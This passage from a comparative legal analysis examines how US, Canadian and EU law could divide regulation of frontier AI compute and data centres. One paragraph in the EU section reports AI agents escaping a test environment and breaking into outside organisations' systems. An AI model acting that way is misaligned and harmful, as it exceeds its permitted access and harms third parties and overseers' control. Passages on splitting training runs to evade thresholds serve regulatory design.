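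The Court has extended the rule twice since then. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), it held that Congress could not make local police run background checks on handgun buyers. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), it held that Congress could not forbid states to authorise sports betting, because telling a legislature not to pass a law is also giving it an order.

### What Congress can still do

The simplest option is direct regulation. Congress can impose a duty on a company and pay federal officials to enforce it, as it does with nuclear reactors.

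Congress can also use conditional pre-emption, which lets a state choose between regulating an activity to federal standards and leaving it to a federal regulator. The Supreme Court approved this approach in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), a case about a federal strip-mining law. If a state declined to submit a programme that met the law's standards, the federal government had to regulate mining there at its own expense. A compute statute could do the same for data centre inspections, though Congress would have to fund enough federal inspectors to cover every state that declined.

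Congress can also influence state policy by attaching conditions to federal funding. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of certain highway funds from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. Such conditions must be clear and related to the purpose of the spending, and they cannot require a state to violate the Constitution.

*NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) limited how far Congress can use funding to pressure states. Under the Affordable Care Act, a state that refused to expand Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes, could lose all its existing federal Medicaid funding. That money made up over 10% of the average state's budget, and the Court held that a threat that large left states no real choice. The highway money at stake in *Dole* was less than 0.5% of South Dakota's budget. New grants for data centre inspectors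 would probably be constitutional, but a threat to cancel a state's Medicaid money unless it inspected data centres would almost certainly be struck down.

### The radioactive waste compacts

The states' other option was to cooperate through interstate compacts, which are agreements that work like contracts. A compact needs the consent of Congress if it might interfere with federal power, and that consent turns it into federal law. A compact could therefore bind states more firmly than the Australian agreements between governments, which courts generally cannot enforce.

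By 1992 Congress had approved nine waste compacts covering 42 states, but the Court counted only three working sites, all open since before the 1980 Act. One of them, in Nevada, closed at the end of that year. There are now ten compacts, and they have produced one new disposal site, in Andrews County, Texas, which opened in 2012, 32 years after the Act. A private company also runs a site at Clive, Utah, but it did not result from the compacts' search for host states.

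Two disputes show how hard it was to hold a chosen host state to its promise, as neither state ended up with a disposal site. Nebraska joined the Central compact, which selected it as host, but it refused to license the site in 1998. A federal judge found that Nebraska had acted in bad faith, and the state settled for $141 million in 2004. North Carolina received about $80 million from the Southeast compact to develop a site, then stopped work and withdrew from the compact in 1999. The Supreme Court held in 2010 that the state did not have to repay the money.

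The compacts had an unusually difficult job because every member wanted disposal space but few communities wanted to live near it. Companies also produced less waste as disposal became more expensive, which made new sites less urgent. A compact on reporting training runs would not require any state to host something dangerous. California, New York and Illinois could use one to share an incident office and a team of auditors for their frontier AI Acts, which already have matching definitions. However, changing a compact usually requires approval from every member's legislature, so the rules could easily fall behind the technology.

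### How states can stop a reactor

Federal control of reactor safety does not give companies a right to build reactors. California decided in 1976 to approve no new nuclear plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of high-level waste permanently. Pacific Gas and Electric, a utility, argued that this was a safety rule, which only the federal government could make.

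The Supreme Court upheld California's law in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), usually called *PG&E v. California*. The Court agreed that federal law occupied the whole field of nuclear safety, but held that states kept their traditional authority over whether a plant was needed and what it would cost. California had defended its law on economic grounds, saying that storing waste without a permanent solution might become very expensive, and the Court accepted that reason without looking for a hidden motive. Section 274 supports the result because it preserves state regulation "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards".

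States cannot always avoid federal control by giving economic reasons for their laws. In 2013 a federal appeals court struck down Vermont laws that could have closed the Vermont Yankee plant, because the evidence showed that legislators' real concern was radiation. Courts may therefore have to decide why a legislature acted, which is difficult when its members voted for different reasons.

The same distinction would matter if Congress put the safety of frontier AI entirely under federal control. State laws about model safety, including the three frontier Acts, could be preempted, but a state could probably still refuse a data centre because it would raise household power bills or use too much water. As a result, a developer with a federal safety licence might have nowhere to build. Congress could override those decisions, but it would have to say so clearly and enter a dispute that goes far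 beyond safety.

### Applying the nuclear model to compute

The division of work used in nuclear regulation suits data centres fairly well. A federal regulator could license the few largest sites and supervise the companies that train frontier models, while willing states licensed the more numerous smaller data centres. States already deal with these sites over land, water and electricity, so their inspectors would have some local knowledge. The federal regulator would cover smaller sites in states that declined, so it could start work before any state joined.

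The boundary between the two would need to account for training runs split across sites. Suppose the federal regulator licensed any site that could perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If each chip could perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and ran at 40% of full speed, a site would need a federal license once it had about 32,000 chips. A developer could rent 20,000 chips in Alder and 20,000 in Birch, and complete a run of about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days without using a federally licensed site. GAO's investigators exploited a similar weakness when they arranged several purchases that were dangerous only when combined.

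The NRC now tracks the most dangerous radioactive sources in a national database, and licensees in every state must report a transfer by the end of the next business day. A compute regulator could likewise require large operators in every state to report their customers' usage to a shared database. It could then add up a customer's computing in Alder and Birch, if both states defined "customer" the same way and companies could not use subsidiaries to conceal their total usage.

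Some features of nuclear regulation would not carry over to compute. Congress could use critical mass as a boundary in 1959 and leave it alone because it depends on physics, while a compute threshold is a judgment about risk that becomes outdated as chips and algorithms improve. A badly handled radioactive medical source mostly threatens people nearby, so a state that licenses carelessly mainly endangers its own residents. But a careless state could license a data centre whose customers train a model that causes harm anywhere in the world, which is a reason to require identical rules on more subjects than the NRC does.

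The biggest difference from AI models is that nobody can copy radioactive material. If someone steals a radioactive source from a hospital, an inspector can discover the loss by counting what is left, and the police may be able to find the source with a radiation detector. If someone copies a model's weights, the originals stay in place and the copies can spread without leaving a physical trace. Chips are more like radioactive material, because inspectors can count them and a licence can require their owner to report a sale. A licensing system modelled on section 274 could therefore control who runs large clusters and how they protect the models on them, but it could not recover a model after a copy had leaked.

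## Canada: securities regulation and the carbon-price backstop

Canada has tried two ways of setting a national rule on matters that its provinces also regulate. From 2009 governments worked towards a single regulator for securities such as shares and bonds, but they stopped 12 years later without bringing it into operation. Carbon pricing did take effect, under a 2018 Act that set a national minimum price and imposed a federal charge only where a province's own system fell short. Conditional pre-emption similarly lets a US federal regulator act where a state declines to. The Supreme Court of Canada's rulings on both efforts suggest how far the Canadian Parliament could regulate frontier compute without the provinces' agreement.

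### The 2011 ruling on a national securities Act

Each of Canada's ten provinces and three territories regulates its own securities market. In 2010 the federal government drafted a national Securities Act, which provinces could choose to join, and asked the Supreme Court whether it would be valid. Canadian governments can request such advisory opinions, called references. Australia's High Court and the US Supreme Court decide only actual disputes, which is partly why the flaw in Australia's template company law went untested for about nine years.

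The government relied on section 91(2) of the Constitution Act, 1867, which gives Parliament power over trade and commerce. One branch of that power covers trade across borders, and the other covers general matters that affect trade throughout the country. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Reference re Securities Act* (2011) sets out five questions for deciding whether a law fits the general branch:

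- Is the law part of a general regulatory scheme?
- Does a regulatory agency oversee the scheme?
- Does the law concern trade as a whole rather than a particular industry?
- Would the provinces, acting alone or together, lack the constitutional power to enact it?
- Would leaving out a province endanger the scheme in the rest of the country?

A law does not have to pass all five, but the draft Act did badly on the last three. The judges unanimously found that it mainly governed the day-to-day business of selling securities, which falls under the provinces' power over property and civil rights. Making the scheme optional also hurt the federal government's case, because a scheme designed to run without some provinces could hardly depend on all of them taking part.

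The Court left Parliament room to legislate on systemic risk, the danger that a failure in one part of the financial system will spread to the rest, and on the collection of national data. The provinces could also pass laws on these subjects, but they could not guarantee a lasting national scheme because any of them could withdraw.

### The cooperative scheme

Governments redesigned the scheme to comply with the ruling. Each province would enact a model Act on everyday securities regulation, while Parliament would pass a narrower Act on systemic risk and financial crime. One national authority would enforce both under a council of federal and provincial ministers. This would have combined mirror law with direct national law and added a shared enforcement agency, which Australia's workplace safety scheme lacks.

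British Columbia, Ontario and the federal government agreed to the plan in 2013. Canada Gazette's *Order Dissolving the Canadian Securities Regulation Regime Transition Office* (2023) records that four more provinces or territories joined by 2015, followed by Nova Scotia in 2019 and Newfoundland and Labrador in 2020. Quebec and Alberta stayed out.

Quebec also challenged the plan in court. At least half of the council of ministers, including the members for Ontario and British Columbia, had to approve changes to the model Act. A majority of Quebec's Court of Appeal thought this improperly restricted the provincial legislatures. The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously disagreed in *Reference re Pan-Canadian Securities Regulation* (2018). Ministers could only propose changes to the model, and each legislature could reject them or amend its own Act differently. An agreement between governments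 could not take away that freedom, even if it claimed to.

The Court upheld the scheme because the scheme could not force any legislature to keep its law uniform. *Protecting Parliamentary Sovereignty*, an article in the Alberta Law Review, criticises the ruling for allowing governments to bypass parliamentary sovereignty and accountability in the name of cooperation. The criticism has some force in practice, because a legislature that rejects a negotiated text may upset its partners and lose influence over the regulator. But legislatures are still legally free to depart from the agreed text, and the history of Australia's safety Acts suggests that they do.

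The scheme never took effect. Its implementation body suspended work in March 2021 after repeated delays to the legislation, and in June the House of Commons defeated a clause that would have allowed another C$12 million for the federal transition office. Investment Executive's *Provincial divides could deepen with national regulator nixed* (2021) blamed a lack of political momentum and dwindling funds. Nearly eight years had passed since the first agreement, including about three spent on Quebec's reference. The favourable court ruling removed the legal doubt but gave the provinces no new incentive to act quickly.

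### The passport system

The provinces coordinate through a passport system instead. A Vancouver company that wants to sell shares in British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec files its prospectus with British Columbia's regulator, whose approval automatically counts in the other two provinces. The regulators also agree on detailed rules, called national instruments, which each adopts under its own law.

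Sonia LeBel, Quebec's minister responsible for Canadian relations, welcomed the suspension of the national project in 2021. According to the Government of Québec's *Minister of Finance's reaction to the suspension of activities* (2021), she thought the project should give way to the "successful Passport System". The Passport System spares companies many duplicate reviews, and it began in 2008 without a transfer of power.

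The main gap in Canada's passport system for securities regulation is that Ontario, which has the country's largest capital market, never joined. Other regulators accept Ontario's decisions, but Ontario makes its own decisions about companies based elsewhere, usually relying on another regulator's review. Enforcement is even less unified. Many provinces automatically apply trading bans imposed by another province's regulator, but fines do not carry over in the same way, and each regulator decides which cases to pursue. No provincial regulator is responsible for systemic risk across the market.

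A passport for compute would reduce paperwork by letting a developer file one safety framework or incident report with its home province. But it could not supply a rule that a province lacked. If Alberta had no rule on training runs, Alberta law would contain no requirement for another province's approval to satisfy.

### Why provinces cannot refer their powers

An Australian-style referral would have avoided many of these difficulties, but Canada's constitution does not allow one. Nova Scotia proposed a bill that would have let it and Parliament hand each other law-making powers, including power over employment. In *Attorney General of Nova Scotia v. Attorney General of Canada* (1951), the Supreme Court held that neither legislature could do this. The constitution divides power to protect citizens, so legislatures cannot change that division by agreement.

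The following year the Court allowed a less direct method. A Prince Edward Island board controlled local potato sales, and Parliament had authorised the federal cabinet to give the board power over sales to other provinces and abroad. In *P.E.I. Potato Marketing Board v. Willis* (1952), the Court upheld the arrangement because the board was an agency, not a legislature. The board could then regulate the province's whole potato trade, using powers from both levels of government. Provinces can give powers to federal agencies in the same way.

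A legislature can also adopt another's rules, including future changes to them, through incorporation by reference. In *Coughlin v. Ontario Highway Transport Board* (1968), the Court upheld a federal Act under which provincial boards licensed trucking between provinces on the same terms as local trucking. Parliament could therefore write a template law on training runs, and a province could apply the text as its own law to matters under provincial control.

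A federal compute inspectorate could therefore hold powers under both federal and provincial Acts. It would also face fewer obstacles in court than the Australian company regulator did, because each province's superior court can hear cases under both kinds of law. But any province could repeal its Act and withdraw the powers it had granted.

One clause of the constitution, section 94, resembles a referral. It lets Parliament make uniform laws on property and civil rights for Ontario, New Brunswick and Nova Scotia if their legislatures adopt them. Parliament has never used it, partly because it omits Quebec and a province that adopted such a law might be unable to take back its power.

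### How the carbon-price backstop works

The Greenhouse Gas Pollution Pricing Act of 2018 took a different approach by letting provinces act first. It works in four steps:

1. The federal government publishes a minimum standard, covering the price of emissions and the range of emissions that must carry a price. The price started at C$20 a tonne in 2019 and was to reach C$170 in 2030.
2. Each province chooses its own system. British Columbia had a carbon tax, for example, while Quebec limited total emissions and let companies trade permits.
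3. Federal officials assess whether each system meets the standard.
4. If a system falls short, the federal cabinet lists the province under the Act, and the federal charge applies there. The money goes back to the province or to people and businesses in it.

The Act has two separate charges, so a province can come under one without the other. The first applied to fuels such as petrol and natural gas. The second covers large industrial emitters, which pay only for emissions above a limit based on their industry's average but still have a reason to cut emissions.

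Most provinces agreed to a national framework in December 2016. The Act passed in June 2018, the industrial charge began in January 2019, and the fuel charge began in four provinces that April, 28 months after the agreement. At the rate Epoch AI measured, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre would grow 16-fold in that time. The carbon-price backstop was still much faster than the securities scheme, mainly because no province could delay the start by refusing to take part.

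A federal backstop can leave a gap when a province repeals its own rule. Alberta repealed its consumer carbon tax at the end of May 2019, and the federal fuel charge did not begin there until January 2020. Seven months without a carbon price make little difference to the climate, but in that time a developer could complete two 90-day training runs without reporting either. A compute backstop would therefore need to take effect automatically when a province's rule lapsed, without waiting for a cabinet decision.

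### The 2021 test for national concern

Saskatchewan, Ontario and Alberta challenged the Act. In March 2021 the Supreme Court upheld it six to three under Parliament's power to make laws for the "peace, order, and good government" of Canada. This power covers matters of national concern, and the majority set out a three-part test for identifying them.

The federal government must first show, with evidence, that the matter is of sufficient concern to the country as a whole. The matter must then be specific, identifiable and different in kind from provincial concerns, and the provinces must be unable to deal with it alone. One province's failure to deal with it must cause grave harm beyond that province's borders. Finally, the court weighs the effect on provincial power against the harm that would follow if Parliament could not act.

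Chief Justice Wagner, writing for the majority, defined the matter narrowly, as minimum national standards for the stringency of carbon prices. Greenhouse gases cross borders, so one province's failure to act harms the others. The backstop also helped the Act pass the last part of the test, because provinces could still design their own systems and the federal charge applied only where those systems were too weak.

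Among the dissenting judges, Justice Côté accepted the majority's test but thought the Act gave the cabinet too much freedom to decide who would pay and how much. Justice Brown thought the Act dealt with provincial matters, such as property and natural resources. He and Justice Rowe also objected to defining a federal power as the power to set "minimum national standards", since Parliament could describe almost any provincial subject that way. Their concern is a good reason to define a compute matter by a specific cross-border danger. Defining it as "the security and reporting of very large training runs" would leave out the hospitals, schools and employers that "minimum standards for AI" would cover.

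A 2023 ruling shows the limits of federal power over individual projects. The Impact Assessment Act required federal approval for large projects such as mines and power plants. The Court held, five to two, that the Act's main scheme was invalid, partly because officials could refuse a project because of effects outside federal control. Parliament narrowed the Act in 2024. A federal statute could require approval for a data centre that would damage fish habitat, but officials could not rely on that damage to regulate the centre's noise, land use and power bills.

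### What happened to uniformity

Carbon pricing was never fully uniform across Canada, because the Act set a minimum and allowed several kinds of system. It became less uniform once governments began making exceptions. In October 2023 the federal government suspended the charge on home heating oil, which is most common in the Atlantic provinces. Saskatchewan, where most homes use natural gas, objected to the unequal treatment and in 2024 stopped sending the federal government the charge on residential gas heating. The federal rule was valid, but the federal government relied on a utility owned by Saskatchewan to collect the charge.

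The consumer charge ended on 1 April 2025, when Prime Minister Mark Carney's government set its rate to zero and stopped requiring provinces to have one. British Columbia ended its own carbon tax the same day, while Quebec kept its permit market. The industrial charge remains in the Act and matters for data centres that run on their own gas plants.

The industrial minimum has also come under pressure. Saskatchewan suspended its industrial carbon price in April 2025, and the federal government did not immediately impose its own. Alberta froze its price at C$95 a tonne, although the federal minimum was due to rise to C$110 in 2026. In November 2025 the federal and Alberta governments agreed to negotiate a new path for Alberta's price. The strength of a backstop depends on the federal government's willingness to use it, and using it against a province that is also an important investment partner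 can be politically difficult.

### Equivalency agreements

Under the Canadian Environmental Protection Act, 1999, a federal regulation applies throughout the country, but the cabinet can suspend it in a province that has signed an equivalency agreement with the federal government. To qualify, the province must have an equivalent rule and let residents ask for an investigation of a suspected offence. Agreements last up to five years, and either government can end one early with three months' notice.

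Nova Scotia used such an agreement for coal power. Federal rules would have required old coal plants to meet a strict emissions limit or close. The province instead capped emissions from its whole electricity system, which let its utility decide where to make the cuts. The federal government accepted the cap because it expected it to reduce total emissions by a similar amount.

For compute, this order of events is safer than a backstop. The federal rule would apply from the first day, even in a province still drafting its own, and again if an agreement ended. But equivalency would be harder to judge. Officials can compare two coal rules in tonnes of carbon dioxide, but they have no common unit for an annual audit and a stricter security standard. Equivalency would suit measurable duties best, such as deadlines for reporting a run.

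### AIDA and federal AI law in 2026

Canada has no federal compute rule for a province to match. The closest attempt was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), part of a wider bill introduced in June 2022. It would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, leaving many details to regulations. AIDA mostly covered activities in interprovincial or international trade, so it relied on a narrower constitutional basis than the general branch of the trade power, on which the federal securities proposal failed in 2011. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

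The government does not plan to revive it. DLA Piper's *Canada unveils national AI strategy* (2026) reports that the strategy released in June favours several narrower bills over one AI statute. The strategy also promises C$50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which would evaluate models and publish the results, but it creates no legal duty for developers to submit their models.

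One of the narrower bills is C-34, introduced on 10 June 2026. It would place duties on AI chatbot services, including duties on how they respond to users in crisis, and ban chatbots from posing as humans, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026). A new regulator would enforce these duties. They concern services that people use, so they would not apply to a developer that trained a frontier model in Canada and kept it for internal use.

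For data centres, the federal government has so far relied on promises. In September 2026 it published five principles on matters such as power prices, water and public disclosure. The 23 initial signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but the principles include no penalties (Hemmadi, *AI giants sign federal pledge that Canadian data centres will bring benefits*, 2026). Dru Jay of the Council of Canadians, an advocacy group, told CP24 that a company could break its commitments with "no consequences at all from the federal government" (*Why federal guidelines for AI data centres are facing pushback*, 2026).

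AI minister Evan Solomon said the federal government lacked the jurisdiction to enforce the principles, according to MobileSyrup's *Canada introduces guidelines, but not regulation, for AI data centres*. He is largely right about electricity, zoning and local water supply, but the government can attach conditions to its own money. It asked for proposals for AI data centres above 100 megawatts and received more than 160, according to the Government of Canada's *Securing Canada's Global AI Advantage*. Without a new statute, a funding contract could require the operator to keep records of large training runs. This requirement would bind only companies that wanted the money, and Meta's planned C$13 billion complex near Edmonton shows that some can build without federal funding.

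### How provinces control power for data centres

Provinces already have binding rules on who can connect to their grids. Since 2023, Quebec has required the energy minister's authorisation for projects that use 5 megawatts or more, and a 2025 Act strengthened the government's control over large allocations, according to the law firm BLG (2026). RRI Canada's *Tightening Oversight of Power Distribution* (2026) explains that a draft regulation published in 2026 would count the electricity already promised to a customer over the previous four years for the same site and use. Under a 5-megawatt threshold, a data centre already promised 4 megawatts could not avoid review by asking for 2 more. The total would not include power at the customer's other sites, so a company could still avoid review by dividing its computing among several sites.

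Quebec also uses electricity pricing. Hydro-Québec's *A new rate for data centres and a rate adjustment for blockchains* proposed charging large data centres an average of 13 cents per kilowatt-hour, about twice the usual rate for large customers, subject to approval by the province's energy regulator. Existing data centres would move to the new rate over five years.

British Columbia requires data centres, but not mines, factories or forestry companies, to compete for electricity. A law passed in November 2025 lets the government regulate how utilities supply power for data processing, including AI, according to the Government of British Columbia's *Industrial Electricity Allocation Framework* (2026). The provincial utility, BC Hydro, offered an initial 400 megawatts over two years and planned to choose the winners in September 2026 (Hemmadi's *AI data centres will have to compete for B.C.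 power*).

Alberta matters most because it accounts for more than 90% of planned AI data centre projects in Canada, according to DLA Piper. In 2025 its grid operator limited new large connections to a total of 1,200 megawatts until 2028, after receiving requests for more than 16,000. The province then encouraged data centres to provide their own power stations, which protects other customers from shortages. But a security duty in the connection rules would not cover a site that never connected to the grid. Alberta would have to attach the duty to the power station's approval or pass a separate Act.

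All three provinces are rationing electricity rather than managing the dangers of AI. They could impose duties on sites fairly easily, since they have authority over land, utilities and most local business. They have less reason to regulate developers strictly, because the host province would lose the investment, while the harm from a dangerous model could occur anywhere.

### Which powers could support a federal compute rule

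Parliament would not have to rely on provincial cooperation alone. The table compares four federal powers that could support a compute statute.

| Federal power | Rule it could support | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| General trade and commerce | Reporting of frontier training runs and management of risks to the whole economy | Courts may see it as a law about one industry |
| National concern | Minimum standards for model security and incident reporting | The government must prove a risk of grave harm across provincial borders |
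| Criminal law | A ban on very large training runs without specified safety measures | The power suits prohibitions better than continuous supervision |
| Works "for the general Advantage of Canada" | Site duties at the largest data centres | Provinces would probably see it as a takeover |

The securities rulings suggest how to draft a law under the trade power. A federal Act that licensed every data centre and set its water use, working hours and customer contracts would resemble the Act that failed in 2011. An Act limited to collecting data on training runs and preventing economy-wide harm would be closer to the systemic risk law that the Court approved in 2018. Alberta's share of planned projects would help the government on the fifth question, because a national reporting scheme without Alberta would miss most of the computing it was meant to cover. The third question is harder, because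 the government would have to show that frontier models affect trade as a whole, not just the companies that build them.

The national concern doctrine also offers a reasonable argument, since a model trained in Alberta could be used to attack a hospital network in Nova Scotia. The argument would depend heavily on evidence of the risk. In the carbon case, the parties agreed that climate change was a serious threat, but there is no comparable agreement about how likely a frontier model is to cause a catastrophe. A court would be more likely to accept a narrow reporting duty than a power to approve every large training run.

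The criminal law power avoids some of these questions, and Parliament can combine it with provincial licensing. Federal law makes most lotteries a crime but exempts those licensed by a province, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in *R. v. Furtney* (1991). Parliament could similarly prohibit training runs above 10²⁶ operations unless a federal or approved provincial regulator had licensed them. A province that issued licences carelessly would weaken the rule for everyone, so Parliament would need to set conditions for every licence.

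The power over works is the most direct. Section 92(10)(c) of the Constitution Act, 1867 lets Parliament declare that a local work, such as a railway or grain elevator, is for the general advantage of Canada. This brings the work under federal authority even if the province objects. Parliament has used this power for nuclear facilities. A data centre is also a physical work, so a declaration covering sites above a certain size could put their security and operation under federal law. It would not by itself cover a developer that rented the chips from another company. Parliament has rarely made such declarations in recent decades, and one aimed at Alberta's data centres would almost certainly provoke a serious political dispute.

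A backstop would be easier for provinces to accept, but copying the carbon scheme exactly would leave a loophole. Each tonne of carbon dioxide is priced separately, so it does not matter how many provinces a company operates in. A compute threshold, however, applies to the total computing used in a training run. If each rule counted only local computing, a developer could avoid reporting a run by splitting it between British Columbia, under an approved provincial rule, and Alberta, under the federal one. The federal minimum would therefore have to require every province to count the whole run, and operators to share enough information to make that possible.

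## European Union: the AI Act and the NIS2 Directive

The EU's AI Act already does in 27 countries what a Canadian backstop would have to do. It counts all the computing used to build a model, wherever the chips are, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the duties that depend on that total. However, the EU regulates data centres mainly through directives, which each country has to write into its own law. Some countries still hadn't finished doing this for NIS2, the main cybersecurity directive, two years after the deadline.

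### Conferred powers and two kinds of EU law

The EU belongs in this comparison because a court enforces the division of powers in its treaties, much as courts do in a federation. It is not a state, however, and its members can leave, as the United Kingdom did in 2020. The EU can legislate only where the treaties give it the power to do so. The AI Act rests mainly on the power to harmonise national laws so that the EU's internal market works properly. In 2000 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, annulled a directive banning most tobacco advertising because this power does not let the EU regulate business in general. The AI Act also exempts AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

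EU law prevails over conflicting national law in areas where the EU has the power to act. The Court of Justice established this principle, known as supremacy, in *Costa v ENEL* (1964). National judges must set aside any national rule that conflicts with EU law, though a few constitutional courts, including Germany's, claim a right to refuse in exceptional cases.

The EU's two main kinds of legislation are regulations and directives. A regulation applies directly to companies in every member state from the date it sets. A directive sets a result and a deadline, and each country then passes its own law to achieve the result, a step called transposition. A directive therefore orders national legislatures to pass laws, and the US Supreme Court says Congress cannot give states that kind of order.

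Until a country transposes a directive, companies there may have no duty to follow it. In *Marshall* (1986), the Court of Justice held that a directive cannot by itself impose obligations on a private party. A regulator therefore cannot use an untransposed directive to fine a data centre company, although a citizen can sometimes rely on one against the government.

### Which models the AI Act covers

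The AI Act is a regulation. Its model rules apply to general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. Providers must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The rules apply to any company that places a model on the EU market, even if it has no office in Europe.

Providers have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if the model's training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state Acts. The cluster of 100,000 chips described at the start, running at 40% of full speed, would pass the EU threshold in just under three days.

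A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that a model will pass it. Providers reserve chips for large training runs well in advance, so they should often have to notify the Commission before training ends. They can argue that a model is safe despite passing the threshold, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or number of users, which makes it harder for a provider to avoid the rules by stopping just short of the threshold.

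The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council (the body of national governments) objects within a few months. No national parliament has to vote. This process is much quicker than amending a referred text in Australia, and amending a mirror law is slower still.

Modified models are harder to regulate. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of the modified model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If a company used 5 × 10²⁴ operations to remove the safeguards from an openly available model trained on 3 × 10²⁵, it would have used a sixth of the original compute. It would not normally take on a provider's duties, however dangerous the modified model was.

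### What developers have to do

The provider of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model, including by testing it as an attacker would
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The last duty requires a developer that rents chips to make sure that the data centre building and equipment holding its model are secure. The developer will probably have to write this into its contract with the data centre's operator. The model rules put no duty on the operator, so if the operator breaks the contract, the Commission has to pursue the developer.

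The Act leaves many details undefined, such as how soon "without undue delay" is. A code of practice published in July 2025 fills them in. It gives developers two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights. They have ten days if someone has died and fifteen for other serious harms. The theft provision covers a case that California's Act might not cover.

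Signing the code is voluntary. Following it is an accepted way to show compliance with the Act, and companies that refuse must show compliance by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. Meta has the same legal duties as the other companies, but the Commission may find it harder to decide whether Meta has met them.

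### Start dates and the 2026 amendments

The EU phased in the AI Act, then changed some of the dates in 2026 through amendments known as the AI Omnibus.

| Date | What applies from then | Changed in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models | No |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties | No |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for models already on the EU market before August 2025 | No |
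| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring | Delayed by 16 months |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | Delayed by a year |

*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, lists the new dates. The amendments also gave companies until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the output of systems already on the market, and banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without the subject's consent. They left the main duties for frontier developers in place.

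### How the Commission has used its powers

Only the Commission, through its AI Office, can enforce the model rules. The office can demand documents, evaluate models and order a company to fix a problem. When these powers began, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with turnover below €500 million, including start-ups that the civil penalties in the American state Acts would not cover.

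The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks, on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 providers received them. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) explained that one set of questions concerned safety and the other copyright and transparency. A company risks a fine just for giving a misleading answer.

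The AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic came after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems over the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, while an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, disclosed the requests in October. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarised a Euronews report. No fine or recall is publicly known.

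Bot Mutiny adds that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, so a company could argue that it did not cover an agent in a test environment. But the Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run and count later versions as part of the same model. If a related model was already on sale in Europe, the Commission could argue that the duty to reduce risks covered the test version too.

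The dispute matters for frontier compute because a developer could train a model in Europe and use it only inside the company, for instance to do AI research. If the Act's duties begin only when a model reaches the market, they might not cover that model, even if it were more capable than any on sale. Australia's proposed security duty is better designed in this respect because it would apply throughout development.

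The compute figures that developers report are also difficult to check. The AI Office can demand records and test a model, but the model rules do not let it search a company's premises, which the Commission can do when it investigates a cartel.

### The parts left to national authorities

National authorities enforce most of the Act's other rules, including those for high-risk systems. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name these authorities and give the Commission a single point of contact. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 had notified their contact point, according to a report citing a European Parliament briefing.

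The Act lets these authorities demand technical documents and, under certain conditions, an AI system's source code. National rules must provide for fines of up to 7% of turnover for prohibited practices. The Act also requires authorities to have enough permanently available staff who understand AI, data and cybersecurity, but it sets no minimum number, so a country can name an existing consumer or telecoms regulator and add very few people.

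Gaps of this kind can weaken any regulation that relies on national enforcement. The European Commission's *July infringements package* (2026) includes a case about the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers the computer systems of banks and other financial firms. The act applies directly, but member states must write the rules on penalties. Spain, France and Latvia had not notified the Commission of all their rules almost 18 months after the deadline. The AI Act avoids this problem for general-purpose models because it sets the fines itself and has the Commission impose them.

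### What NIS2 requires of data centres

NIS2, adopted in December 2022, replaced a 2016 cybersecurity directive. It covers 18 sectors, including energy, health and digital infrastructure, and applies to most medium and large companies that sell cloud computing or data centre services. These companies must manage risks to their computer systems and to the places that house them. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within about a month. For the most important companies, countries must set a maximum fine of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

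NIS2 is the closest the EU comes to an operator duty for frontier compute, but it covers security and not what the computers are used for. For example, a cloud company must report a break-in, but NIS2 does not require it to report that a customer has begun a very large training run. The directive also excludes data centres that a company runs for its own purposes. A developer that trained models in its own data centre and sold no computing to others could therefore fall outside the data centre provisions, even though its model might be worth more to a thief than anything in an ordinary commercial data centre.

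### How many countries missed the deadline

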